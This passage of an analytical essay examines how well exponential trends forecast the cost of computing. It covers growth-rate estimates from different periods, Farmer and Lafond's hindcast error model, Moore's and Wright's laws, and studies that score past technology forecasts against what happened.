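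A former chip designer made a similar point in the comments, using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware. A 100-fold improvement took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the most recent took 11. That last period ends with the AMD card that the post added to Kurzweil's chart as evidence that the trend had continued.

The author's best reply was that prices can fall without any improvement in the chips. Another commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit margin was 80–90% of the sale price. If Nvidia sold at cost, price-performance would rise five- to tenfold. But that could happen only once and would leave no profit to pay for research. It would also provide at most one of the three orders of magnitude that the forecast requires.

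### How the period changes the growth rate

Forecasters who agree on an ordinary exponential can still get very different answers by fitting it to different periods. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years for 2011–2017, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century and every eight years over 75 years.

| Period | Source | Hardware measured | Years for a tenfold gain | Logarithmic growth rate |
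|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years to about 2017 | AI Impacts | Mixed | 8 | 29% |
| 25 years to about 2017 | AI Impacts | Mixed | 4 | 58% |
| 2006–2021 | Epoch AI | All GPUs, 32-bit | 8.2 | 28% |
| 2006–2021 | Epoch AI | Best-value GPU each month, 32-bit | 9.8 | 23% |
| 2011–2017 | AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 10–16 | 14–23% |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | AI chips weighted by spending, bit-operations | 5.8 | 40% |

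Over ten years, the slowest of these rates gives a fourfold improvement and the fastest gives more than 300-fold. Epoch AI's current rate gives 54-fold.

Two datasets support the low figure for 2011–2017. The first combined peak speeds from Wikipedia with launch prices. From it, AI Impacts judged that the best hardware had improved at a rate between half an order of magnitude in eight years and one order of magnitude in ten. The second used archived pages from Passmark, a website that tests graphics cards. AI Impacts took the 95th percentile of the 50 best-value cards, because the very top scores looked like errors, and found a doubling time of 3.7 years, or a tenfold gain every 12 years.

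Both datasets show slow progress throughout 2011–2017, with no slowdown during that period. Some of the contrast with the longer trends may therefore come from differences in what they measure, as AI Impacts acknowledged. AI Impacts also warned that its researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably make the results look more believable than they should. The same habit could pull any new estimate towards the trend its author already expects.

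The choice of hardware also matters. In Epoch AI's 2006–2021 data, the best-value GPUs improved tenfold every 9.8 years, just outside AI Impacts' range. GPUs used in machine learning improved tenfold every 6.9 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate was partly because laboratories had started buying better GPUs.

The 2023–2025 series is even more sensitive to what people buy. Epoch AI gives nearly every chip a single price for the whole period, so almost all the measured growth comes from buyers switching chips. That is a sensible way to measure what AI companies get for their money. But the TPU v6e was already on sale in the third quarter of 2024 and still had the best price-performance in the data at the end of 2025, so a series that tracked only record-setting chips would have been flat over those five quarters.

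Epoch AI fitted its trend to data from 2023 through the end of 2025 because earlier sales data were sparse and later figures were incomplete. Those 12 quarters contain one major change of chip generation, Nvidia's move to Blackwell. It came late in the period, which makes the fitted line steep. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year, compared with 49% from the fitted line.

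The 2006–2021 GPU trend is probably the best starting point for forecasting AI hardware over the next decade. It covers the right kind of hardware and several chip generations, and Epoch AI chose the start date independently of the growth rate, because programmers could not use earlier GPUs for general computing. The faster growth since 2023 justifies raising the estimate somewhat, but three years dominated by one product change are not enough to replace the longer trend. A forecaster who goes back to assuming a tenfold gain every four years needs a specific reason, such as a new kind of chip with a known cost and production date.

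## How fast trend forecasts lose accuracy: tests on past data

Even a growth rate from a well-chosen period doesn't show how far off a forecast is likely to be after 10 or 20 years. Forecasters can estimate this with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at some past date and then compared with what followed. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made thousands of hindcasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They also derived a formula for how quickly the errors should grow, which forecasters can use to put error bars on new forecasts.

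### Whether shocks fade or accumulate

Costs never fall perfectly smoothly, and the size of the error bars depends on what happens after an unusual year. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, and let μ be the drift, its average yearly change. Two simple models are:

- **Fixed trend line:** yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ
- **Random walk with drift:** yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here e and n are random shocks. Suppose a cost is falling by 10% a year when a shortage pushes it 20% above trend. If the cost follows a fixed trend line, the shock fades, and we should expect next year's cost to be back on the line. If it follows a random walk, shocks accumulate, because each year's fall starts from the previous year's actual cost. The cost then stays about 20% above the old line unless a later shock offsets the first.

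The two models also start their forecasts from different costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fits a fixed trend line to the cost of solar electricity, which had recently risen because of expensive materials. The forecast drops sharply in its first year because it returns immediately to the trend line. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest, higher cost.

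The same issue arises with the rise in AI chip rents during 2026. If computing prices follow a fixed trend line, they will eventually return to it, but if they follow a random walk, the setback is permanent on average. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead, though most of their series were too short for a formal test of which model is right.

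### The error formula

To forecast τ years ahead with a random walk, start from the latest cost and add τ times the estimated drift. The estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes. K is the yearly volatility, the standard deviation of the shocks. The forecast then has two sources of error:

1. **Future shocks.** The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute K²τ.
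2. **Error in the drift.** An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the total is:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The standard error is the square root of this. Errors in the estimated drift add more to it than future shocks do only when the forecast covers more years than the data. Having to estimate K as well multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it with five yearly changes but adds only 6% with 37.

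According to the formula, a very long series is not much better than a moderately long one. For a 20-year forecast, the standard error is 10K with five yearly changes, 5.6K with 37, and 4.7K with the 156 years that Nordhaus covered. Going from 37 years to 156 reduces the error by only 14%, even if the drift never changed. That improvement is small compared with the risk of including decades when the drift was different.

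The estimated drift also depends on only two data points, the first and the last. When we average the m yearly changes, the costs in between cancel, leaving the last cost minus the first, divided by m. An error in the latest data point changes both the slope and the starting point of the forecast.

### The correction for correlated shocks

The formula assumes that one year's shock says nothing about the next. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to come before another fast year, and likewise for slow years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying part of each shock into the following year:

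yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here v is a new, independent shock each year, and θ is the share that carries over. They used θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Correlated changes cancel less often, so the forecast errors are larger. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximation for long forecasts based on plenty of data, which multiplies the error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, this factor is 1.9, which raises the standard error by 38%.

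The value of 0.63 for θ is uncertain because it depends on the estimation method. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it made the predicted errors match the errors in their hindcasts. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25. They rejected that value in a statistical test because the errors it predicted were too small.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may mean that something besides correlated shocks made the forecasts worse. Changes in the drift are an obvious candidate, since the data contain several structural breaks that the model omits. If so, 0.63 is still a useful correction for technologies whose drift changes about as much as it did in this sample, but it could be too small for those with bigger breaks.

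### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. For each of the other 53, they estimated the drift and K at every possible starting year, using the six years of data up to that year, and then forecast costs for every later year in the series up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

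Six years is a very short window, but it left most of each series for testing. Before pooling the errors, they divided each by the estimated K of its technology, because an error that is very large for milk can be trivial for transistors.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. With the correction, the predictions agreed well with the results at almost every horizon. The correction's parameter, θ, was fitted to these same errors, so the match in their overall size is not independent evidence for the formula. The match in how they grow with the horizon is better evidence, because a single value of θ had to work for 20 horizons at once.

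The forecasts also became more accurate as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's drift is stable. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. At longer horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, which is a mild reason to adjust long extrapolations down a little.

There is much less evidence about accuracy at long horizons than one might expect from 6,391 hindcasts. Only nine technologies have enough data for even one 20-year hindcast. Together they supply 121, of which 54 are for US milk. Technologies with longer series supply more hindcasts at all horizons combined, and milk alone supplies 1,270, about a fifth of the total. Successive hindcasts also share most of their data, so they are far from independent.

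Farmer and Lafond checked for some of these problems. They used simulated data to allow for the overlap, and they found similar results when they weighted every technology equally or removed half of them at random. So the general pattern is not due to milk, but a handful of technologies still provide nearly all the evidence about forecasts 20 years ahead.

### A 20-year forecast for transistors

The transistor series covers 38 years, so it has 37 yearly changes. Its drift is −0.50, which means that the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, and its K is 0.24. A 20-year forecast works out as follows:

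- forecast change: 20 × −0.50 = −10, a fall of 4.3 orders of magnitude
- error variance: 0.24² × (20 + 20²/37) = 1.77
- standard error: √1.77 = 1.33, or 0.58 orders of magnitude

With the full correction for correlated shocks, the standard error rises to 0.79 orders of magnitude. The same calculation for shorter forecasts gives:

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost (orders of magnitude) | Standard error, uncorrected | Standard error, corrected |
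|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The central forecast is that the cost of transistors will fall 22,000-fold over 20 years. Two corrected standard errors either side give a range from about 600-fold to 800,000-fold. Even the bottom of this very wide range would be a large fall in cost. The forecast is therefore quite useful for predicting whether transistors will become much cheaper, but much less so for predicting when they will reach a particular price.

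Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This formula can be used to put rough error bars on a series that is too short or irregular to estimate K directly.

For example, Epoch AI's 2006–2021 trend for GPUs has a logarithmic growth rate of 28%, which suggests a K of about 0.23. With 15 years of data, the central forecast for the next ten years is a 16-fold gain in price-performance, and one corrected standard error is a factor of 3.6. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the gain will fall between about 5-fold and 60-fold.

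### Limits of the test

Most long computing charts are used to forecast further ahead than these hindcasts can support. Farmer and Lafond extended one check to 73 years ahead and found little change in the results. But only the milk series is long enough for a forecast more than 34 years ahead, so that check provides almost no evidence about computing.

They did not test century-long data windows either. They suggested that a constant exponential rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less.

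We can run one century-scale hindcast on Nordhaus's series. A forecaster in 1945 with this data back to 1850 would have seen the price of computing fall by 0.6% a year and expected it to fall by about 11% over the next 20 years. It actually fell by 3.8 orders of magnitude. If we use the transistor's K, for lack of a better figure, the corrected standard error is 0.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast misses by more than five standard errors, which should almost never happen if the model is right.

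A forecaster in 1985 who used only the data since 1945 would have done better but still missed the next 20 years by about 3.5 standard errors. Faults in Nordhaus's index may explain some of that miss, but two misses this large in one series suggest that the drift of computing changes more than the model allows.

Series that splice different units together are another problem. Nagy and colleagues, who used much of the same database in their 2013 study, accepted a series only if its unit kept the same function throughout. A watt of solar capacity meets that condition much more easily than a unit of computer power in a series that starts with a human clerk and ends with a Dell computer. Farmer and Lafond's data include some products whose quality changed, such as televisions, but none of their series joins tasks as different as the clerk's and the computer's.

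A single bad splice would look like one large shock, which would raise K and widen the error bars. Chain drift, where many small splicing errors are in the same direction, is harder to detect. It changes the estimated drift but barely affects K, so the forecast would be wrong while its error bars looked normal.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies after using each full series to decide which ones were improving. Someone forecasting in the past would not have had the later data. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was more likely to be dropped, which would have removed some of the worst forecasts from the sample. The dropped series include crude oil, US corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 13% a year. Computing has a much clearer record of improvement than any of these, but the forecasting test probably still understates the risk that an improving technology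 stops improving.

### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future prices for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They used a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and the full correction for correlated shocks. They estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2026, their formula gives a central forecast of 22 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 4 cents to $1.20. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) reports a benchmark export price of 10.9 cents in July 2026 for a common type of Chinese module, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars after allowing for roughly 40% inflation. The central forecast was nearly three times the actual price, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors.

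With the correction, the module price at the end of 2025 falls within the forecast's 95% range. Human Progress, citing an industry report, puts that price at about 9 cents per watt, or between 6 and 7 cents in 2013 dollars. This is 1.6 corrected standard errors below the central forecast. Without the correction, it would be 2.2 standard errors below, just outside the 95% range.

These recent prices may make progress look faster than it was. The 2013 figure was an average selling price, while the July 2026 price is for modules at a Chinese port, before shipping and tariffs. Manufacturers had also built too much capacity. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes several years of price-cutting among Chinese manufacturers, followed by fairly stable prices from 2025 to early 2026. The International Renewable Energy Agency's release *USD 480 Billion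 Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* says competition had pushed prices close to the cost of production. The agency expects costs to keep falling until 2035, but far more slowly than before.

Solar modules still became cheaper much faster than the forecast rate of 10% a year. This error is in the opposite direction to the slight bias in the long-horizon hindcasts, although one technology is weak evidence about bias. The result only mildly supports the method, because the top of the 95% range for 2026 is about 30 times the bottom, so most plausible prices would have landed inside it.

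### Forecasts from time or from production

All these forecasts assume that costs fall exponentially over time. In this literature, "Moore's law" means any such fall, not only the growth in transistor counts. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production costs in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

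If Moore's law is right, a forecaster needs only the date, but if Wright's law is right, progress depends on how much manufacturers produce. In that case, a boom or slump in demand could change the trend.

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws, along with four others, on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. For the remaining laws, errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

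Lafond and colleagues later compared random-walk versions of both laws across 51 technologies and also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Their hindcasts favored Wright's law because they used the actual future production figures. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which would add further error.

The laws agree because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, and a 1% increase in it changes cost by ω%, then cost changes at a constant logarithmic rate of ωr a year, and both laws give the same forecast. For transistors, r is 0.58 and ω is −0.85, which gives −0.49, close to the measured drift of −0.50.

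Cumulative production also smooths out booms and slumps, since one year's output is only a small part of the total. If production grows by about 10% a year, yearly swings in the growth of cumulative production are less than a quarter as large as the swings in production itself. Only a large and lasting change in production can therefore show which law is right, and Nagy and colleagues' data included too few such changes.

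A sustained surge in investment could make the forecasts of Moore's law and Wright's law diverge. If it doubled the growth rate of cumulative transistor production for five years, Moore's law would still forecast a 12-fold fall in cost, but Wright's law would forecast a fall of about 140-fold.

Wright's law would be a poor guide to such a surge if production and costs are linked mainly because falling prices lead people to buy more. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War to separate this effect from the effect of production on costs. Demand depended more on the needs of the battlefield than on prices, and production rose quickly and then fell, so cumulative production did not simply follow time. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and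 had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

An analysis of three sets of wartime data, one covering more than 500 products, attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a general trend over time. If the same split applied to transistors, the five-year surge would cut their cost about 40-fold, which is between the forecasts of the two laws. But the effect of experience varied greatly between products, and results for cars and aircraft may not apply to chips.

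Spending on AI chips is growing fast enough for this question to matter in practice. To use Wright's law, a forecaster has to decide what counts as experience. Cumulative production of AI chips alone is growing very quickly from a small base, but the AI boom has much less effect on the growth rate if experience includes every transistor ever made. A surge in spending can also raise prices before it lowers costs, as it did in 2026.

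## Published technology forecasts compared with outcomes

Published forecasts provide a separate test of extrapolation from hindcasts, which apply one fixed rule to every technology. Forecasters choose which trends to extend, and they may hope for a particular answer or have something to sell. The most famous published forecasts concern computer chips.

### Moore's forecasts

When Moore published his curve in 1965, he had data on only a handful of simple chips. The number of components per chip had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would keep doubling for another ten years, a thousandfold increase. By 1975 the projection had come true, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*.

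Moore then added newer products, such as memories and microprocessors, to his data and revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From 1975 to 2000, doubling every year would have multiplied the count by 34 million, and doubling every two years by about 5,800. The slower rate was about right on average for Intel's processors, despite the uneven progress that Tuomi found. A forecast that kept the 1965 rate because it had worked for a decade would have been too high by a factor of nearly 6,000.

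In a 1975 speech, Moore also extrapolated the diameter of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to show how ridiculous such extrapolations could be. He got a wafer nearly two metres across by 2000, but the industry reached 30 centimetres. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* tells this story and describes a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives who looked about ten years ahead. One forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Moore noticed that together these implied a manufacturing cost of $30,000 a year for the whole industry. He thought the forecast of gates per wafer was ridiculous, but it came true. The forecast of total output, which he had considered perceptive, was far too low.

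Moore's law was also partly a target. From the 1990s an industry association published a roadmap of what engineers had to achieve and by when, and Moore called the trend more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. IBM similarly managed the pace of its hard disks, raising their density by about 25% a year until 1991, which kept profits high, and aiming for 60% after smaller competitors began to catch up. So the success of Moore's forecast is weaker evidence about trends that no industry has organised to maintain.

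People who forecast the end of Moore's law did worse. In 1978, IBM scientists predicted that it would last ten more years, and in 1988 they predicted the same again. Moore expected it to end when chip features reached 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997.

### Clock speed, memory and disks

Forecasts based on an industry roadmap could still fail. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen exponentially for decades. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart that extends this growth to 2016, using projections from the industry's 2002 roadmap. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, the year before the book came out, and fell far short of the projections.

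The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller. Suppose a new generation of chips has transistors 30% shorter and narrower, so that twice as many fit in the same area. The capacitance of each also falls by 30%, and it can switch about 40% faster. The heat from each square centimetre then changes as follows:

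- **Voltage falls by 30%, clock speed rises by 40%:** 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 1, so the heat stays the same
- **Voltage stays the same, clock speed rises by 40%:** 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2, so the heat doubles
- **Voltage and clock speed both stay the same:** 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so the heat rises by 40%

By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower chips' operating voltage much. A transistor that runs at a lower voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when it is off. The leakage grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the switch-on voltage. With the operating voltage nearly fixed, every increase in clock speed made chips harder to cool.

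Engineers continued to shrink transistors, so transistor counts kept growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors for more cores. But heat still rises in the last of the three cases, so a chip may have to leave some of its transistors idle, a problem known as dark silicon. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2011), a blog post on high-performance computing, described designers putting more emphasis on accelerators, which are circuits specialised for particular functions.

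Using clock speed as a proxy for overall computing power would have led to large errors after 2004. Computations per dollar kept growing, though programs whose steps must run in order gained much less.

Progress in memory slowed more gradually. A forecaster in 1998 who extended the previous growth in DRAM capacity to 2010 would have expected a 256-fold increase, but it grew only about 32-fold. SRAM, a faster kind of memory, became cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

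The trend in hard-disk price-performance broke suddenly with the Thai floods. Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate had put the improvement at a steady 40% a year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought more than twice as much storage in early 2014 as it did just before the floods, but it bought roughly the same amount. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that several computing companies struggled to offer services at prices they had set expecting disks to keep getting cheaper.

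### Aircraft and particle accelerators

In 1953, the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers. The curve implied that vehicles would reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after, according to the writer Damien Broderick, quoted in The Technium. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

The forecast looks less impressive when we try to reproduce it. The Technium gives record speeds of about 7 km/h in 1903, 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h. Extrapolating at a constant exponential rate from the 1905 and 1953 records gives orbital speed in about 2003, and using the 1903 record instead gives about 1983. To get 1957, the Air Force must have drawn a curve whose growth rate increased over time. If it had assumed a constant rate, the forecast would have been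 decades too late and few people would retell the story.

The forecast also relied on data from aircraft, but the vehicle that reached orbit was a rocket. Military jets later reached about three times the speed of sound, but airliners still fly just below it because drag rises sharply near that speed and flying faster takes much more fuel. *Nothing Lasts Forever* uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as its example of an economic dead end. Even with rockets included, the trend lasted only about 16 years after the forecast, since no crew has flown much faster than the Apollo astronauts did.

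*Big and Small* (Ekers 2009) reports that the energy of particle accelerators increased 10-billion-fold in the 60 years from 1930, doubling every 1.8 years. Each type of accelerator improved until it reached a limit, and a new type then continued the growth. Kurzweil expects the same pattern in computing.

In 1954 the physicist Enrico Fermi presented the accelerator curve and extended it to 1994, projecting a machine that would encircle the Earth and cost $170 billion. By 1994 the Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago with a ring about 6 km around, had reached more than half of the collision energy he projected. It collided two beams head-on, which releases far more usable energy than firing one beam at a fixed target. Fermi's estimate of the energy was good, but his estimates of the machine's design and cost were far off.

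Growth has since been much slower. The Tevatron reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts in the late 1980s, and the Large Hadron Collider reached 13.6 trillion in 2022. Charts of the trend usually convert these figures to the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a fixed target, which grows with the square of the collision energy. On that scale, energy grew about 57-fold in 35 years, whereas at the old rate it would have grown more than 600,000-fold.

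The main obstacle was money. The US Congress cancelled a larger collider in 1993 as its costs climbed. Ekers describes how scientific fields escape such limits by moving from university to national and then international facilities. The Large Hadron Collider is already international, so accelerator physics has no larger source of funding.

### Nuclear and solar power

Farmer and Lafond, citing work by Mark Cooper, note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Over the same period the actual cost rose two- or threefold. Assuming that the next plant would cost the same as the last one would probably have given better forecasts. They give this as an example of how shared information, herding or vested interests can bias experts.

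Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake with solar power, expecting too little progress. Farmer and Lafond's data show that solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, yet around 2009 The Technium asked why solar cells were not improving exponentially like chips. Extending the price trend gave a better forecast, but it was still too cautious. Farmer and Lafond's central forecast for 2026 was nearly three times the actual price. The nuclear and solar forecasts had errors of about the same size in opposite directions, so no single correction would have fixed both.

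### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Famous forecasts are a biased sample because people remember the best and worst ones. Several researchers have tried to avoid this bias by scoring whole collections of forecasts.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluates 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 5 meant one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard. The share was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% for the other fields. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst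 included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. That statement alone doesn't make clear how likely they thought each item was, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points to a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That is a probability of 17% to 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%.

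Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule based on dates. The predicted date could be off by at most 30% of the forecast horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14% of longer ones. Events were as likely to come early as late. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the study covered 310 forecasts, and an extension that raised the total to 1,055 again found that short-term forecasts were more accurate.

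The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy later commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20. Because the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one, these similar success rates imply that the typical error in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

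Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, made in the 1990s in sources ranging from official reports to a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

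The scoring rule probably explains most of the difference from the 14% that Fye and colleagues found. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. If a 1996 forecast said a weapon would appear in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their allowed window starts in 2013. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of forecasts were in areas that had advanced and where research was still active. By that standard, a forecast could count as a success even if the technology never arrived.

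An assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found them about evenly split between right and wrong, while Kurzweil himself counted 78% as exactly right. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) divided his 1999 predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated more than half of them strongly wrong.

Vague wording explains part of the gap between the scores Kurzweil gave his predictions and the scores other people gave them. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the review of the 2009 predictions, argued that misunderstanding a prediction tends to lower its score, because most random statements about the future are false. The argument is fair, but it applies to both sets of predictions, so it does little to explain why the later set did worse.

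These results also qualify the finding that forecasts about computing are unusually accurate. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were about how people would use computers in daily life, and even an accurate trend for the cost of computing doesn't help much in predicting that.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | 45% |
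| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event within 30% of the horizon | About 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |
| *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* | 105, from 1999 | Ratings by 34 volunteers | More than half strongly wrong |

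### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The results range from 14% to 76%, which says more about the scoring rules than about forecasters. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed most of these studies, including the one by Mullins, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He gave seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions.
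2. The facts needed to check a precise forecast may be missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources lacked figures for that exact year.
3. Forecasters rarely give probabilities. Being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% confidence and terrible for someone who claimed 90%.
4. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll from the same year, to show how difficult the forecasts were.
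5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check.
6. The studies are not experiments, so they cannot easily show what made some forecasts better than others.
7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need today.

The lack of a baseline is an especially serious problem. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find the model of guessing convincing. Kott and Perconti describe a study with a clearer comparison. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of skill, though from a very small sample.

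### Trends against expert judgement

Forecasts from quantitative trends predicted timing better than expert judgement did. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. In Mullins's study, 48% of the forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts.

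That threefold gap probably overstates the advantage of trends. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, and some were very hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood such forecasts.

The trend forecasts came from only three documents, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst was wider than the gap between the two methods. Forecasts were right 68% of the time in a NASA report on space, 43% in a United Nations study of urban population, and 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture. With so few documents, we can't separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the subject.

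Mullins also cites Carbone and colleagues, who found that quantitative forecasts became less accurate when experts adjusted them. But Moore made an expert adjustment in 1975 when he halved his forecast growth rate, and it prevented an enormous error. This mixed evidence best supports starting from the measured trend and departing from it only for a specific technical reason.

Trend forecasts often get the date wrong. Slightly more than half of Mullins's trend forecasts missed a window that is 12 years wide for a 20-year forecast, even though many concerned quantities already being measured, such as city populations.

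## How errors in a series change a forecast date

A trend can continue just as expected and still give a date that is years out. How many years depends on the kind of error and on how far away the threshold is. For a trend with constant growth:

years to the threshold = gap in orders of magnitude / growth in orders of magnitude per year

Suppose some use of AI will become affordable once computing is 100 times (two orders of magnitude) cheaper. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, a little slower than Epoch AI's current estimate, it gains log₁₀(1.4) ≈ 0.146 orders of magnitude a year, so the wait is 2 / 0.146 ≈ 13.7 years.

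### Level errors and rate errors

A level error makes the starting point or the threshold wrong by some factor. It moves the date by a fixed number of years, however distant the threshold is:

| Size of the level error | Shift at 1.4-fold growth a year | Shift at 10-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 10-fold | 6.8 years | 1 year |
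| 100-fold | 13.7 years | 2 years |

The cost axis in Nordhaus's 2001 paper appears to be off by seven orders of magnitude. At the slower growth rate, an error of that size would move a forecast date by 48 years.

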